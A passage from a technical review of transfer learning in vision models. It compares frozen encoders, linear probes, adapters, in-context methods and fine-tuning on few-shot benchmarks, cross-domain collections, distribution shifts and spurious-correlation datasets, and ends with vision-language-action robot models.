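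They trained three standard few-shot methods on eight datasets. Pre-training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 points over no pre-training. Labelled pre-training on a different dataset raised it by 23.8 points. The standard benchmarks therefore overstate the accuracy a developer can expect without a large labelled collection of very similar images. The difference was about 10 points in these tests.

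This is an average, and training on a different dataset sometimes worked better. In 20-way, 5-shot episodes on Omniglot, the best of seven outside datasets beat Omniglot's own training classes by 10.9 points. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used older and smaller methods, including matching and prototypical networks, so the size of the gap may be different for encoders with much broader training.

### Modern encoders on the same benchmarks

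The results from 2017 to 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, because an encoder limited to miniImageNet is trained on 38,400 photographs of 64 classes, while a developer today can download one trained on millions of images. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested DINO, an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels, by assigning each query to the class with the nearest average. It also tested DINO after further training on episodes from the benchmark's training classes. The encoder stays fixed during the test episodes in every row of the table.

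| Encoder | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12 trained on the benchmark (Tian and colleagues) | 62.0% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 86.0% |
| DINO as downloaded | 88.8% | 97.0% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| DINO with further training on the benchmark | 93.1% | 98.0% | 81.1% | 92.5% |

With a larger encoder and the same further training, Hu and colleagues reached 99.0% on five-shot miniImageNet and 97.5% on five-shot CIFAR-FS. Scores this high make it hard to distinguish between methods, but researchers still use these benchmarks. For example, *DVLA-RL* (2026) evaluates a new few-shot method on miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and CIFAR-FS.

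The results on miniImageNet make DINO look better than it is, because the benchmark's images come from ImageNet and the encoder had already trained on photographs of the test classes, though without their labels. Hu and colleagues do not think this matters much. CLIP, which learned from a different dataset of captioned photographs, reached 98.1% accuracy on five-shot episodes after the same further training.

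On CIFAR-FS, DINO as downloaded did worse than the small ResNet-12, possibly because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide. Further training on similar images, done once for the whole benchmark instead of once per episode, raised its one-shot accuracy by 22 points. A frozen encoder can thus fail on ordinary classes when the images look unlike its training data. Newer encoders do much better on these images. A linear probe on the largest *DINOv3* (2025) encoder reaches 96.0% on CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS, although that probe has to distinguish all 100 classes and trains on far more than five examples of each.

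Much current work on few-shot classification uses a harder set of 11 image collections, where the classifier must choose among all the classes in a collection. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to frozen encoders on this set in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*. Using images alone, a medium-sized DINOv3 encoder averaged 62.0% accuracy with one example per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with 16.

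Vision-language encoders can also use the name of each class, because they place text and images in one space. Bensaid and colleagues treat the name as extra examples. Suppose the images of a class scatter around its centre with variance σ², and the vector of its name misses that centre with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from n images with average x̄ and a name with vector t is then

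(n x̄ + κt)/(n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

The name therefore counts as κ additional images. For vision-language encoders, they estimate that κ is between four and eight. With κ = 4, the name has 80% of the weight when there is one image and 20% when there are 16.

Using names in this way with a frozen encoder called PE-Core-L, they reached 87.1% with one example per class and 91.4% with 16. The best published results among dozens of more elaborate methods using CLIP were 76.1% and 86.8%. Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. When Bensaid and colleagues gave existing methods the same PE-Core-L features, those methods did no better than the logistic regression, though they tested only methods that keep the encoder frozen. With CLIP's weaker features, the same logistic regression reached 71.1% and 81.4%, about five points below the best of the elaborate methods, some of which change the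 encoder's weights.

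## Few-shot tests in new domains, and features that adapt to the task

The test images in miniImageNet look much like its training images, which favours a frozen encoder. Two benchmarks from 2019 removed that advantage. In both, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs may be tested on drawings, satellite images or X-rays. The inputs and classes are new, but the task in each episode is still to identify what kind of thing an image shows.

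### Meta-Dataset

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image collections, including ImageNet, handwritten characters, quick line drawings, aircraft, fungi and traffic signs. Its episodes are less regular than the usual 5-way, 1-shot kind, with up to 50 classes and 500 support images, and some classes have many more examples than others. Two collections, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, contribute no training classes.

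One comparison paired an encoder trained only on ImageNet with either a nearest-neighbour readout or a new output layer trained on the support set. The second method scored about two points higher on flowers (85.5% vs 83.1%) and fungi (38.2% vs 36.2%), but over 20 points higher on traffic signs (66.8% vs 44.6%) and handwritten characters (60.9% vs 37.1%). These gains don't measure the effect of unfreezing the encoder, because the second method also changed the readout and fine-tuning the encoder was optional.

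The effect of the encoder's training data is easier to isolate. With the same nearest-neighbour readout, training on classes from eight collections instead of ImageNet alone raised accuracy on handwritten characters from 37.1% to 74.6%, well above what the ImageNet encoder reached with a trained output layer. On traffic signs, which neither encoder had trained on, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 40.1%. The broader training helped with some of the kinds of image it included, but did not improve the features for everything. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues likewise found that pre-training on other classes from the target collection helped most when the collection was specialised.

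### From crop leaves to chest X-rays

In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) ordered four image collections by how much they differ from ordinary photographs. The closest is CropDiseases, which contains colour photographs of leaves. EuroSAT's satellite images are in colour but have no perspective. ISIC's close-ups of skin lesions have no perspective and don't show natural scenes. The X-rays in ChestX lack perspective, natural scenes and colour.

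They trained a 10-layer ResNet on miniImageNet by ordinary classification. For each 5-way episode, they then fitted a linear classifier, either keeping the encoder frozen or training all its weights as well.

| Collection | Frozen, 5 examples per class | Fine-tuned, 5 examples | Frozen, 50 examples | Fine-tuned, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 87.5% | 89.3% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| EuroSAT | 75.7% | 79.1% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
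| ISIC | 43.6% | 48.1% | 57.3% | 66.5% |
| ChestX | 25.4% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 35.5% |

Across the first three collections, the gain from fine-tuning grows with distance in percentage points, but not as a share of the remaining errors. With 50 examples per class, fine-tuning removed about a third of the errors on CropDiseases and EuroSAT and about a fifth on ISIC.

On ChestX, fine-tuning made almost no difference. Guessing gives 20% accuracy, and an encoder with random weights reached 21.8% with five examples per class, so the pre-trained features were nearly useless there. Even 50 examples per class amount to only 250 X-rays, which are probably too few to learn new features from.

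Training only the encoder's last layer improved accuracy about as much as training every layer. Averaged over all collections and numbers of examples, accuracy was 64.2% with a frozen encoder, 67.4% when only its last layer was trained, and 67.2% when every layer was. When Guo and colleagues trained every layer, the first one changed most relative to its size, but that change was apparently unnecessary for the improvement.

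Meta-learning did badly on this benchmark. The best meta-learning method, prototypical networks, averaged 59.8%, less than the frozen encoder trained by ordinary classification. Matching networks averaged 50.2%, less than the 54.0% of an encoder with random weights. Guo and colleagues suggest that meta-learning had fitted the encoder to the kind of task found in miniImageNet.

### Current encoders on the same collections

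Larger encoders have raised these scores, but much less on X-rays than on the other collections. In *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested a base-sized CLIP encoder on the same four collections. The table gives accuracy with five examples per class. LP++ is a linear probe that also uses the class names, and Semantic Probe is Zhao and colleagues' addition to LoRA. The last row comes from *Florence* (2021), which describes an earlier general-purpose vision model.

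| Method | CropDiseases | EuroSAT | ISIC | ChestX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, frozen (Guo and colleagues) | 87.5% | 75.7% | 43.6% | 25.4% | 58.0% |
| CLIP, frozen, with LP++ | 94.5% | 87.5% | 48.5% | 23.9% | 63.6% |
| CLIP with LoRA | 96.2% | 92.6% | 50.7% | 24.4% | 66.0% |
| CLIP with LoRA and Semantic Probe | 96.9% | 93.4% | 56.0% | 25.8% | 68.0% |
| Florence, adapted | 97.7% | 90.0% | 57.1% | 29.3% | 68.5% |

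LoRA beat the linear probe by 2.4 points on average, about the same as the gain from fine-tuning the small ResNet. Zhao and colleagues attribute LoRA's strength to attention, which sets how much each part of a transformer's input contributes to each vector. CLIP splits an image into patches and uses one extra vector to summarise them. On these unfamiliar images, the summary vector draws mostly on itself and little on the patches. LoRA changes the matrices that compute attention, and afterwards the summary vector draws on more of the image.

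Semantic Probe corrects the attention further, using the text of the class names to find the relevant patches, and also changes the training loss. It raised the average from 66.0% to 68.0%, but 1.1 of those two points came from richer class descriptions written by a language model.

The chest X-ray scores seem to reflect a limit of general-purpose encoders, since frozen encoders can do well on X-rays when their training included medical images. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compares linear probes for detecting a collapsed lung by AUROC, the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. The medical encoder Ark+ reached 0.964, compared with 0.870 for the general-purpose DINOv2. This was a yes-or-no task, so the scores can't be compared with ChestX accuracies. In most classification tasks, fine-tuning did not significantly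 improve the best medical encoders, but it consistently improved encoders with weaker probes.

With a strong encoder and many labels, how much images differ from ordinary photographs is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning will help. *Task Matrices* (2025) compares fine-tuning with a linear probe on a base-sized DINOv3. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 97.0% to 98.8% on EuroSAT's satellite images and from 83.5% to 84.5% on textures. The gains were larger on two collections of street photographs, from 85.7% to 98.9% for traffic signs and from 66.9% to 97.0% for house numbers. A likely reason is that a general-purpose encoder represents the presence of a sign or number more strongly than the exact digits on it, so the difficulty would come from the kind of distinction required rather than from unfamiliar images.

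In *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), fine-tuning DINOv3 gave inconsistent gains over a probe on the frozen encoder and lowered scores on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs. In *CoCoT-EEG* (2026), which used recordings of brain activity, linear probes came close to fine-tuning on tasks similar to pre-training and fell further behind as the tasks became less similar.

A developer can also choose a method for each domain. One team in *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (2026) did this with a detector that finds objects from a text description. In one domain, better descriptions raised its score from 11.2 to 23.4 out of 100 with no weight changes. In another, the team fine-tuned the detector on 60 images and raised the score from 9.1 to 36.1. The detector that scored 9.1 had used no examples, so the second gain reflects access to labels as well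 as the change in weights.

### Four ways to adapt features to a task

Fine-tuning fits the whole encoder to each task, but much smaller changes can also make its features depend on the task. One family computes the changes from the support set in a single pass. CNAPs (conditional neural adaptive processes), a method from 2019, uses the scaling and shifting of FiLM layers and works as follows:

1. A small network encodes each support image, and the average of the results serves as a summary of the task.
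2. Other small networks turn this summary into a scale γ and a shift β for each channel of a frozen image encoder.
3. The encoder, with these scales and shifts in place, computes vectors for the support and query images.
4. A last network produces the classifier's weights from the support vectors.

The small networks learn to do this from many earlier tasks, and no weights need training for the new one.

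The toy objects show why rescaling can help. Suppose the encoder outputs colour at twice the scale of shape, so the red square is (2, 1) and the blue circle is (0, 0). The support set contains a red square and a blue square labelled "yes" and a blue circle labelled "no". The "yes" average is (1, 1) and the "no" average is (0, 0). A red circle at (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2 from "yes" and 4 from "no", so the nearest-average readout wrongly labels it "yes". But the "yes" examples differ in colour and share a shape, which is evidence that colour doesn't matter. If rescaling based on the task summary multiplies colour by 0.1, the squared distances become 1.01 from "yes" and 0.04 from "no", and the readout correctly labels the red circle "no".

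At the last layer, this rescaling amounts to a better readout, since a linear classifier could itself give colour a small weight. In earlier layers, it can also keep later layers from discarding information about shape.

TAFE-Net, also from 2019, goes further by generating weights for the feature layers from a description of the task. It limits the number of generated values by combining weights shared by all tasks with a small task-specific part. Like CNAPs, it depends on a generator trained on earlier tasks, which may produce poor weights when a new task is unlike them.

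Adapters avoid this dependence because they learn from the support set itself. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (Li, Liu and Bilen, 2021) adds small trainable layers alongside the encoder's frozen ones. Gradient descent fits these layers from scratch for each episode, and the readout then compares queries with class averages of the adapted vectors.

The fourth approach uses attention between the support and query images. When an encoder summarises an unfamiliar image in a single vector, it can overemphasise an accidental pattern that resembles one of its training classes. *CrossTransformers* (2020) addresses this by comparing images part by part. For each region of the query, it uses attention to find the corresponding regions of a class's support images, then measures the distance between the matched parts. The vector that represents a class therefore depends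 on the query.

### Adapters against a stronger readout

Attention of this kind can also sit on top of a completely frozen encoder. In *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification*, Xu, Frank and Holmes (2025) built a readout like this called the MIV-head. It takes each image's patch vectors from several encoder layers and learns how to weight the patches. It then forms a new class vector for every query, giving more weight to the support images most relevant to that query. Training uses only the episode's support set.

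Xu and colleagues compared it with Li, Liu and Bilen's adapters on 17 datasets, using the same ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the same test episodes.

| Collection | Frozen, class averages | Adapters | Frozen, MIV-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 54.7% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| Traffic signs | 49.7% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 89.7% | 84.7% |
| ISIC | 35.6% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| ChestX | 24.3% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
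| Average of all 17 | 63.5% | 73.1% | 75.3% |

The third column shows that the frozen network had the information needed to tell aircraft apart, but class averages of the final vectors did not capture it. The first two columns alone might suggest that the network lacked this information.

The MIV-head is a strong readout, however. With ResNet-50 it has 15.7 million trainable weights, compared with 5.5 million in the adapters, and most of the collections supply an average of around 300 or more support images per episode. It also needs access to the encoder's intermediate layers. It was more accurate on average than a different adapter method when both used a vision transformer trained on labelled images, but moderately less accurate when both used one trained without labels, so freezing the encoder sometimes reduced accuracy.

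### Context-Aware Meta-Learning

The MIV-head must still train its weights for every episode. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (Fifty, Duan and colleagues, 2023) also removes that step with CAML, a method that resembles in-context learning in language models. CAML reads the labelled examples and the query together and outputs a label without updating any weights.

CAML has three parts: a frozen CLIP image encoder, a fixed set of label vectors, and a transformer. For a 5-way, 1-shot episode it works like this:

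1. CLIP turns the five support images and the query into six vectors.
2. CAML joins each support image's vector to the label vector for its class. The query gets a special vector that stands for "unknown".
3. The transformer processes all six joined vectors at once. Each can draw on all the others, and their order makes no difference.
4. A small network reads the query's output vector and predicts one of the five labels.

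The label vectors all have the same length and form equal angles with each other, as wide as possible. For d classes and vectors of length 1, the inner product of any two is

−1/(d − 1)

Three such vectors are 120° apart in a plane, and five are about 104° apart. Equal angles suit labels that are arbitrary in each episode, because no label is closer to one class than to another.

The usual choice, a separate coordinate for each label, also gives equal angles, but only of 90°. Wider angles make labels easier to tell apart. Suppose a unit in the transformer has weights that match one of five label vectors. In Fifty and colleagues' arrangement, its inner product with that label is 1 and with each of the others is −1/4, so softmax gives the matching label a probability of e/(e + 4e^(−1/4)) = 0.47. With separate coordinates, the other inner products are 0 and the probability is e/(e + 4) = 0.40.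 Fifty and colleagues prove, under some symmetry assumptions, that their arrangement gives the highest possible probability.

Training happens in advance, on few-shot episodes drawn from ImageNet, fungi, MSCOCO and paintings, and updates only the transformer and the small parts around it. Keeping CLIP frozen during this stage was important. When Fifty and colleagues used the same training to fine-tune CLIP with a prototypical-network readout, five-shot accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.1% on miniImageNet but fell from 82.0% to 52.5% on aircraft.

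CAML's final representation of an image changes with the task, even though its encoder is frozen. CLIP gives an image the same vector in every episode, and the transformer then computes a new vector that depends on the other images and their labels. In one example, the same five support images could define a task about objects or a task about artistic media. The object task was the natural reading with a photograph of a tower, while an image of embroidery made it more natural to read the task as being about media. CLIP's vector for the embroidery was closest to that of an oil painting, but the transformer grouped it with the other embroidery. Like any conditioning on top of a frozen encoder, though, the transformer can't restore distinctions that CLIP's vectors have lost.

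The main comparison was with the DINO encoder that Hu, Li and colleagues trained further on each benchmark's training classes. CAML had no such training. The table also includes a linear classifier fitted to frozen CLIP vectors in each episode. Each cell gives one-shot, then five-shot accuracy.

| Benchmark | CAML | Benchmark-trained DINO | Linear classifier on frozen CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 96.2%, 98.6% | 95.3%, 98.4% | 86.9%, 96.5% |
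| Pascal (everyday objects) | 82.6%, 89.7% | 72.2%, 84.4% | 72.8%, 84.4% |
| Bird species | 91.8%, 97.1% | 92.3%, 97.0% | 87.9%, 97.2% |
| CIFAR-FS | 70.8%, 85.5% | 84.3%, 92.2% | 61.7%, 83.1% |
| Aircraft | 63.3%, 79.1% | 79.8%, 89.3% | 64.8%, 82.6% |
| ChestX | 21.5%, 22.2% | 27.0%, 32.1% | 23.0%, 27.4% |
| Average of all 11 | 73.6%, 82.0% | 74.9%, 83.4% | 68.0%, 81.4% |

Fifty and colleagues count CAML as matching or beating its rival on eight of the 11 benchmarks. It lost clearly on CIFAR-FS, aircraft and ChestX, which left its average slightly lower. The comparison could be somewhat biased in either direction, because the two systems use different encoders and miniImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet, which CAML's transformer had also trained on.

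Fifty and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-FS to its tiny images, and the other two failures to CLIP, whose training captions may not distinguish a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A380. Switching to a better and much larger encoder, also frozen, raised accuracy on aircraft to 81.8% and 92.1%, above that of the model trained on the benchmark.

CLIP can't be the whole explanation, however, because the linear classifier used the same CLIP vectors and still beat CAML on aircraft and ChestX with five examples per class. CAML's transformer therefore failed to use some information that the linear classifier could. Across all 11 benchmarks, CAML led the linear classifier by 5.6 points with one example per class but only 0.5 with five. Training on earlier tasks seems to help most when the new task has very few examples.

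### One prediction procedure for many encoders

A transformer trained on CLIP vectors is limited to CLIP, because other encoders' vectors can differ in width, scale and arrangement. In *RepICL*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether one learned procedure can work across encoders. Their benchmark, RepShiftBench, pairs 59 datasets with 62 frozen encoders for text, images and audio, in 1,218 combinations. Every episode is 5-way, 5-shot.

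Liu and colleagues found that a logistic regression fitted from scratch in each episode beat every earlier in-context learner they tested, in all 12 settings of the benchmark. They then built RepICL, which is similar to CAML but first standardizes each episode's vectors. It subtracts the average of the 25 support vectors, finds the 24 directions in which they can vary, and rescales each direction to have the same variance. Any encoder's vectors then become lists of 24 numbers, and rotating or uniformly scaling the original coordinates can change only the signs of these numbers. A transformer processes the lists, and RepICL assigns each query to the class whose average output vector is most similar.

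The table gives accuracy averaged over three versions of the test, each of which excluded text, images or audio from training. RepICL-I treats each query separately, while RepICL-T also uses the other unlabelled queries. The rows cover different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| New at test time | Class averages | TabICL (earlier in-context learner) | Logistic regression | RepICL-I | RepICL-T |
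|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 59.6% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Encoder | 70.0% | 72.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Dataset and encoder | 62.9% | 65.8% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| Dataset, encoder and type of data | 64.6% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 71.5% |

RepICL-I beat logistic regression in all 12 settings by a small margin of 0.3 to 1.3 points. It had trained only on text and audio, but it also worked on image encoders. RepICL-I needed the standard form. Its accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when an ordinary projection replaced the step that finds the 24 directions. Applying the same standard form to logistic regression slightly lowered its accuracy, so the gain came from training a transformer on vectors in that form.

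The improvement came from the 36% of queries that lay at least as close to the support average of a wrong class as to that of their own class. On these, RepICL-I was right 27.6% of the time and logistic regression 24.7%. On the remaining queries, logistic regression was slightly better. The unlabelled queries helped RepICL-T most when the five examples of a class were unrepresentative. In those cases, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 33.8% for RepICL-I.

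On a subset of the benchmark, RepICL-I did about as well as LoRA, which changes the encoder for each task. Liu and colleagues did not test episodes with one example per class, where CAML had its largest advantage over a linear classifier.

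## Retraining the last layer or the whole network under distribution shift

In many practical problems, unlike in few-shot tests, the classes stay the same and the data change. A network that learned the class "bear" from black bears may have to recognise polar bears, or a hospital may prepare its tissue slides differently from the one that supplied the training images. The developer has labelled examples from one distribution and needs accuracy on a second, so the method that fits those examples best may not be the most accurate on the second.

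Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning and linear probing on ten shifts of this kind. They also tried a third method, which fits the head on the frozen encoder and then fine-tunes everything from there. The table gives their averages and the results for three individual shifts.

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average of 6 sets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
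| Shifted data, average of 10 sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL, a different photo collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning was 2.2 points better than probing on familiar data but 6.9 points worse on shifted data. Excluding the sketches reduces the gap on shifted data to 5.0 points. The training sets had between 20,000 and more than a million images, so a shortage of training data does not explain the gap.

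### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B is the encoder and v is the head. For a training example with input x and correct output y, a gradient step on the squared error changes B by a multiple of

(y − v·Bx) v xᵀ

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and no training step changes Bu. The encoder's response to u therefore stays as pre-training left it. Its response to the training inputs changes, most of all at the start, when a random head makes large errors. The head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features, but training only fits it to the changed ones.

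Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, the encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies that feature by v. Pre-training has found the ideal values b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct head is v = 1. Even if x₂ is 0 in every training example, linear probing learns v = 1 and is then correct on all inputs.

Fine-tuning from v = 0 increases v and b₁ together until vb₁ = 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79, while b₂ stays at 1. The fine-tuned network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is 21% too low in the direction the data did not cover. Stopping earlier would make this worse, because v would be smaller. If fine-tuning starts from the probe's head, v = 1, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change.

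Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If the pre-trained features are perfect and the head starts at random or at zero, fine-tuning has some error on data outside the training directions throughout training, while a linear probe has none. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on familiar data because it can correct them. The proof that training the head first avoids the distortion covers only perfect features, where probing alone would have been enough, so the evidence for using this method in practice comes from the experiments.

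Some of those experiments test the explanation itself. On a set of 17 animal types, fine-tuning moved the vectors of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Shifted images moved less, as predicted, but the difference is much smaller than in the linear model, where features in directions the training data does not cover do not move at all. Head-first training moved both by about 0.001. As the theory predicts, early stopping did not make fine-tuning as accurate as probing. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing.

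Probing no longer outperformed fine-tuning when the encoder was worse. With an older encoder on the same animal data, probing reached 66% on shifted data and fine-tuning reached 71%. Probing also did worse than fine-tuning on the two shifts designed to imitate the training data closely, one of which is CIFAR-10.1.

### Larger pre-training sets

A randomly initialized head can't be the only cause of lost robustness. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, used eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. For each variant, they trained a network further on that variant and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. The table gives the average change in percentage points for a base-sized vision transformer.

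| Pre-training data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Head first | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million images) | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 | −2.1 |
| LAION-2B (two billion captioned images) | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 | −3.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B network averaged 61.5% accuracy across the variants, compared with 42.7% for the ImageNet-1k network, which was pre-trained on less data. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B network fell to 23.4%, while the ImageNet-1k network rose slightly to 44.0%. All three networks had already learned ImageNet's classes and started with a trained head, which explains why fitting the head first helped the third network so little.

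Most of this collapse came from the training settings. With a different optimiser and a low learning rate, the LAION-2B network lost only 4.8 points. The networks pre-trained on the two largest web collections were still the least robust. Smaller fine-tuning sets also caused larger losses.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem in SigLIP 2, a newer encoder whose head they built from the class names. It lost 25.7 points after fine-tuning, but only 3.1 when they penalised changes to the weights most important for what the network had already learned. LoRA was less dependable than it appears in the table. A LAION-2B encoder with a head made from class names lost 52.5 points with LoRA, compared with 37.4 with full fine-tuning.

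In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), which uses a current encoder to find manipulated regions in images, LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every encoder size. With a large and varied training set, it led by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the choice of method mattered more when training data were scarce. The LoRA versions also lost less accuracy on images that had been processed after manipulation. Head-first training is still in use. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) starts from heads fitted by linear probing when it fine-tunes encoders trained only on images.

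### Misleading cues

Sometimes the images look familiar but a cue that used to predict the label no longer does. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell land birds from water birds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a land bird against water or a water bird against land, so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background. Researchers measure the effect with worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

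Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained whole networks on such data in the ordinary way. They then froze the encoder and replaced the head with a new one fitted on a small set in which every group was equally common. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method with that of Group DRO, which trains the entire network while giving more weight to the groups on which it performs badly.

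| Task | Misleading cue | Original head | New head, same encoder | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Since a new head was enough, these networks must have represented the birds as well as the backgrounds, and the original head had given the background too much weight. In another test that supports this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, and a network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. With the new head, average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue for most images under that weighting.

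The Waterbirds encoder was pre-trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned its bird features there rather than from the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested small networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new head could still classify the bottom half well when it showed a handwritten 7 or 9, or a coat or a dress, but not when it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than the digit. But if the digit was wrong in just 1% of the training images, a new head could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained without the misleading digits.

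Reweighting also has limits on large networks. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer on images with their texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### Choosing layers by the type of shift

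The last layer isn't always the right one to retrain. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) assumed the developer has a small labelled set from the new distribution. They retrained one block of layers at a time, keeping the rest frozen, and compared the results from the best block with those from retraining the whole network.

| What changed | Example | All layers | Best single block | Where it was |
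|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Features | Same 30 classes, new subtypes | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| Outputs | CIFAR-10 with its labels reversed | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last |
| Outputs | Hair colour with balanced groups | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last |

Lee and colleagues prove for two-layer networks that it matters which layer is retrained. Suppose a corruption replaces every input x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. A retrained first layer can undo this exactly by multiplying its input by A⁻¹ before applying its original weights. A retrained last layer may not be able to, because the frozen first layer may discard some of the directions that now carry the signal.

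If every correct output y becomes ty, multiplying the last layer by t solves the problem, but changing the first layer may not. For example, if t = −1 and the last layer's weights are all positive, no change to the first layer can make the network's output negative, because ReLU units never output negative numbers.

The same pattern appeared in natural shifts. On tissue slides from a new hospital, which differ mainly in lighting, retraining only the first layer of a CLIP encoder gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 90.1% for the last. On satellite images, where the shapes and spacing of buildings vary by region, retraining the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers and 36.9% for the last layer alone.

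The gains over full fine-tuning depend on having few labels. On corrupted images, the advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as labels became more plentiful. The gaps across the datasets were also smaller with another optimiser. Finding the best block takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues tried a rule that needs less computation, giving each layer a learning rate in proportion to the size of its gradient relative to its weights. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets but reached only 87.7% on the reversed labels, compared with 93.8% from retraining the last layer.

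### What this means for a new rule

These experiments don't show that new output rules in general call for a new last layer. Reversing the labels is a very special rule. Label 0 becomes 9, label 1 becomes 8 and so on, as in the "dax" and "wug" swap but with ten names. The balanced hair-colour and bird datasets keep the original rule and only require the head to weight existing features differently.

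A new head can also express many rules that group old classes together. Ten classes can be divided into a "yes" group and a "no" group in 1,022 ways. A linear readout can express all 1,022 if each class forms a tight cluster and the ten cluster centres span nine dimensions.

Retraining only the last layer can fail when the new labels don't follow the original classes, such as whether the horse in a photograph faces left. Developers often flip training images at random and keep the label the same, which encourages the encoder to treat mirror images alike. If the encoder has discarded the direction, a new last layer is not enough, even though only the outputs have changed. The type of shift can therefore indicate which layers to retrain, but only if the network has kept the distinctions the new task needs.

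### Robot control models

A frozen encoder usually fails in current robot models. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then learns from demonstrations to output a robot's movements. Both the outputs and many of the images are new to it.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which a new module, the action expert, turns the vision-language model's internal vectors into continuous movements. The module starts with random weights, and its early gradients harm the pre-trained network much as those of a random head do. When instructed to put a spoon in a bin, one model trained this way, π0, picked up a piece of rubbish. Freezing the pre-trained network reduced success to 0%.

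Head-first training can't help here because it needs frozen features that already support a reasonable head. Driess and colleagues trained the pre-trained network to predict coarse versions of the movements as if they were words. The action expert could use the network's vectors, but its gradients stopped before reaching the network's weights. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance as their model. Continuing to train on ordinary images and text also helped the robot keep following instructions, in some tests enough to make blocking the gradients unnecessary.

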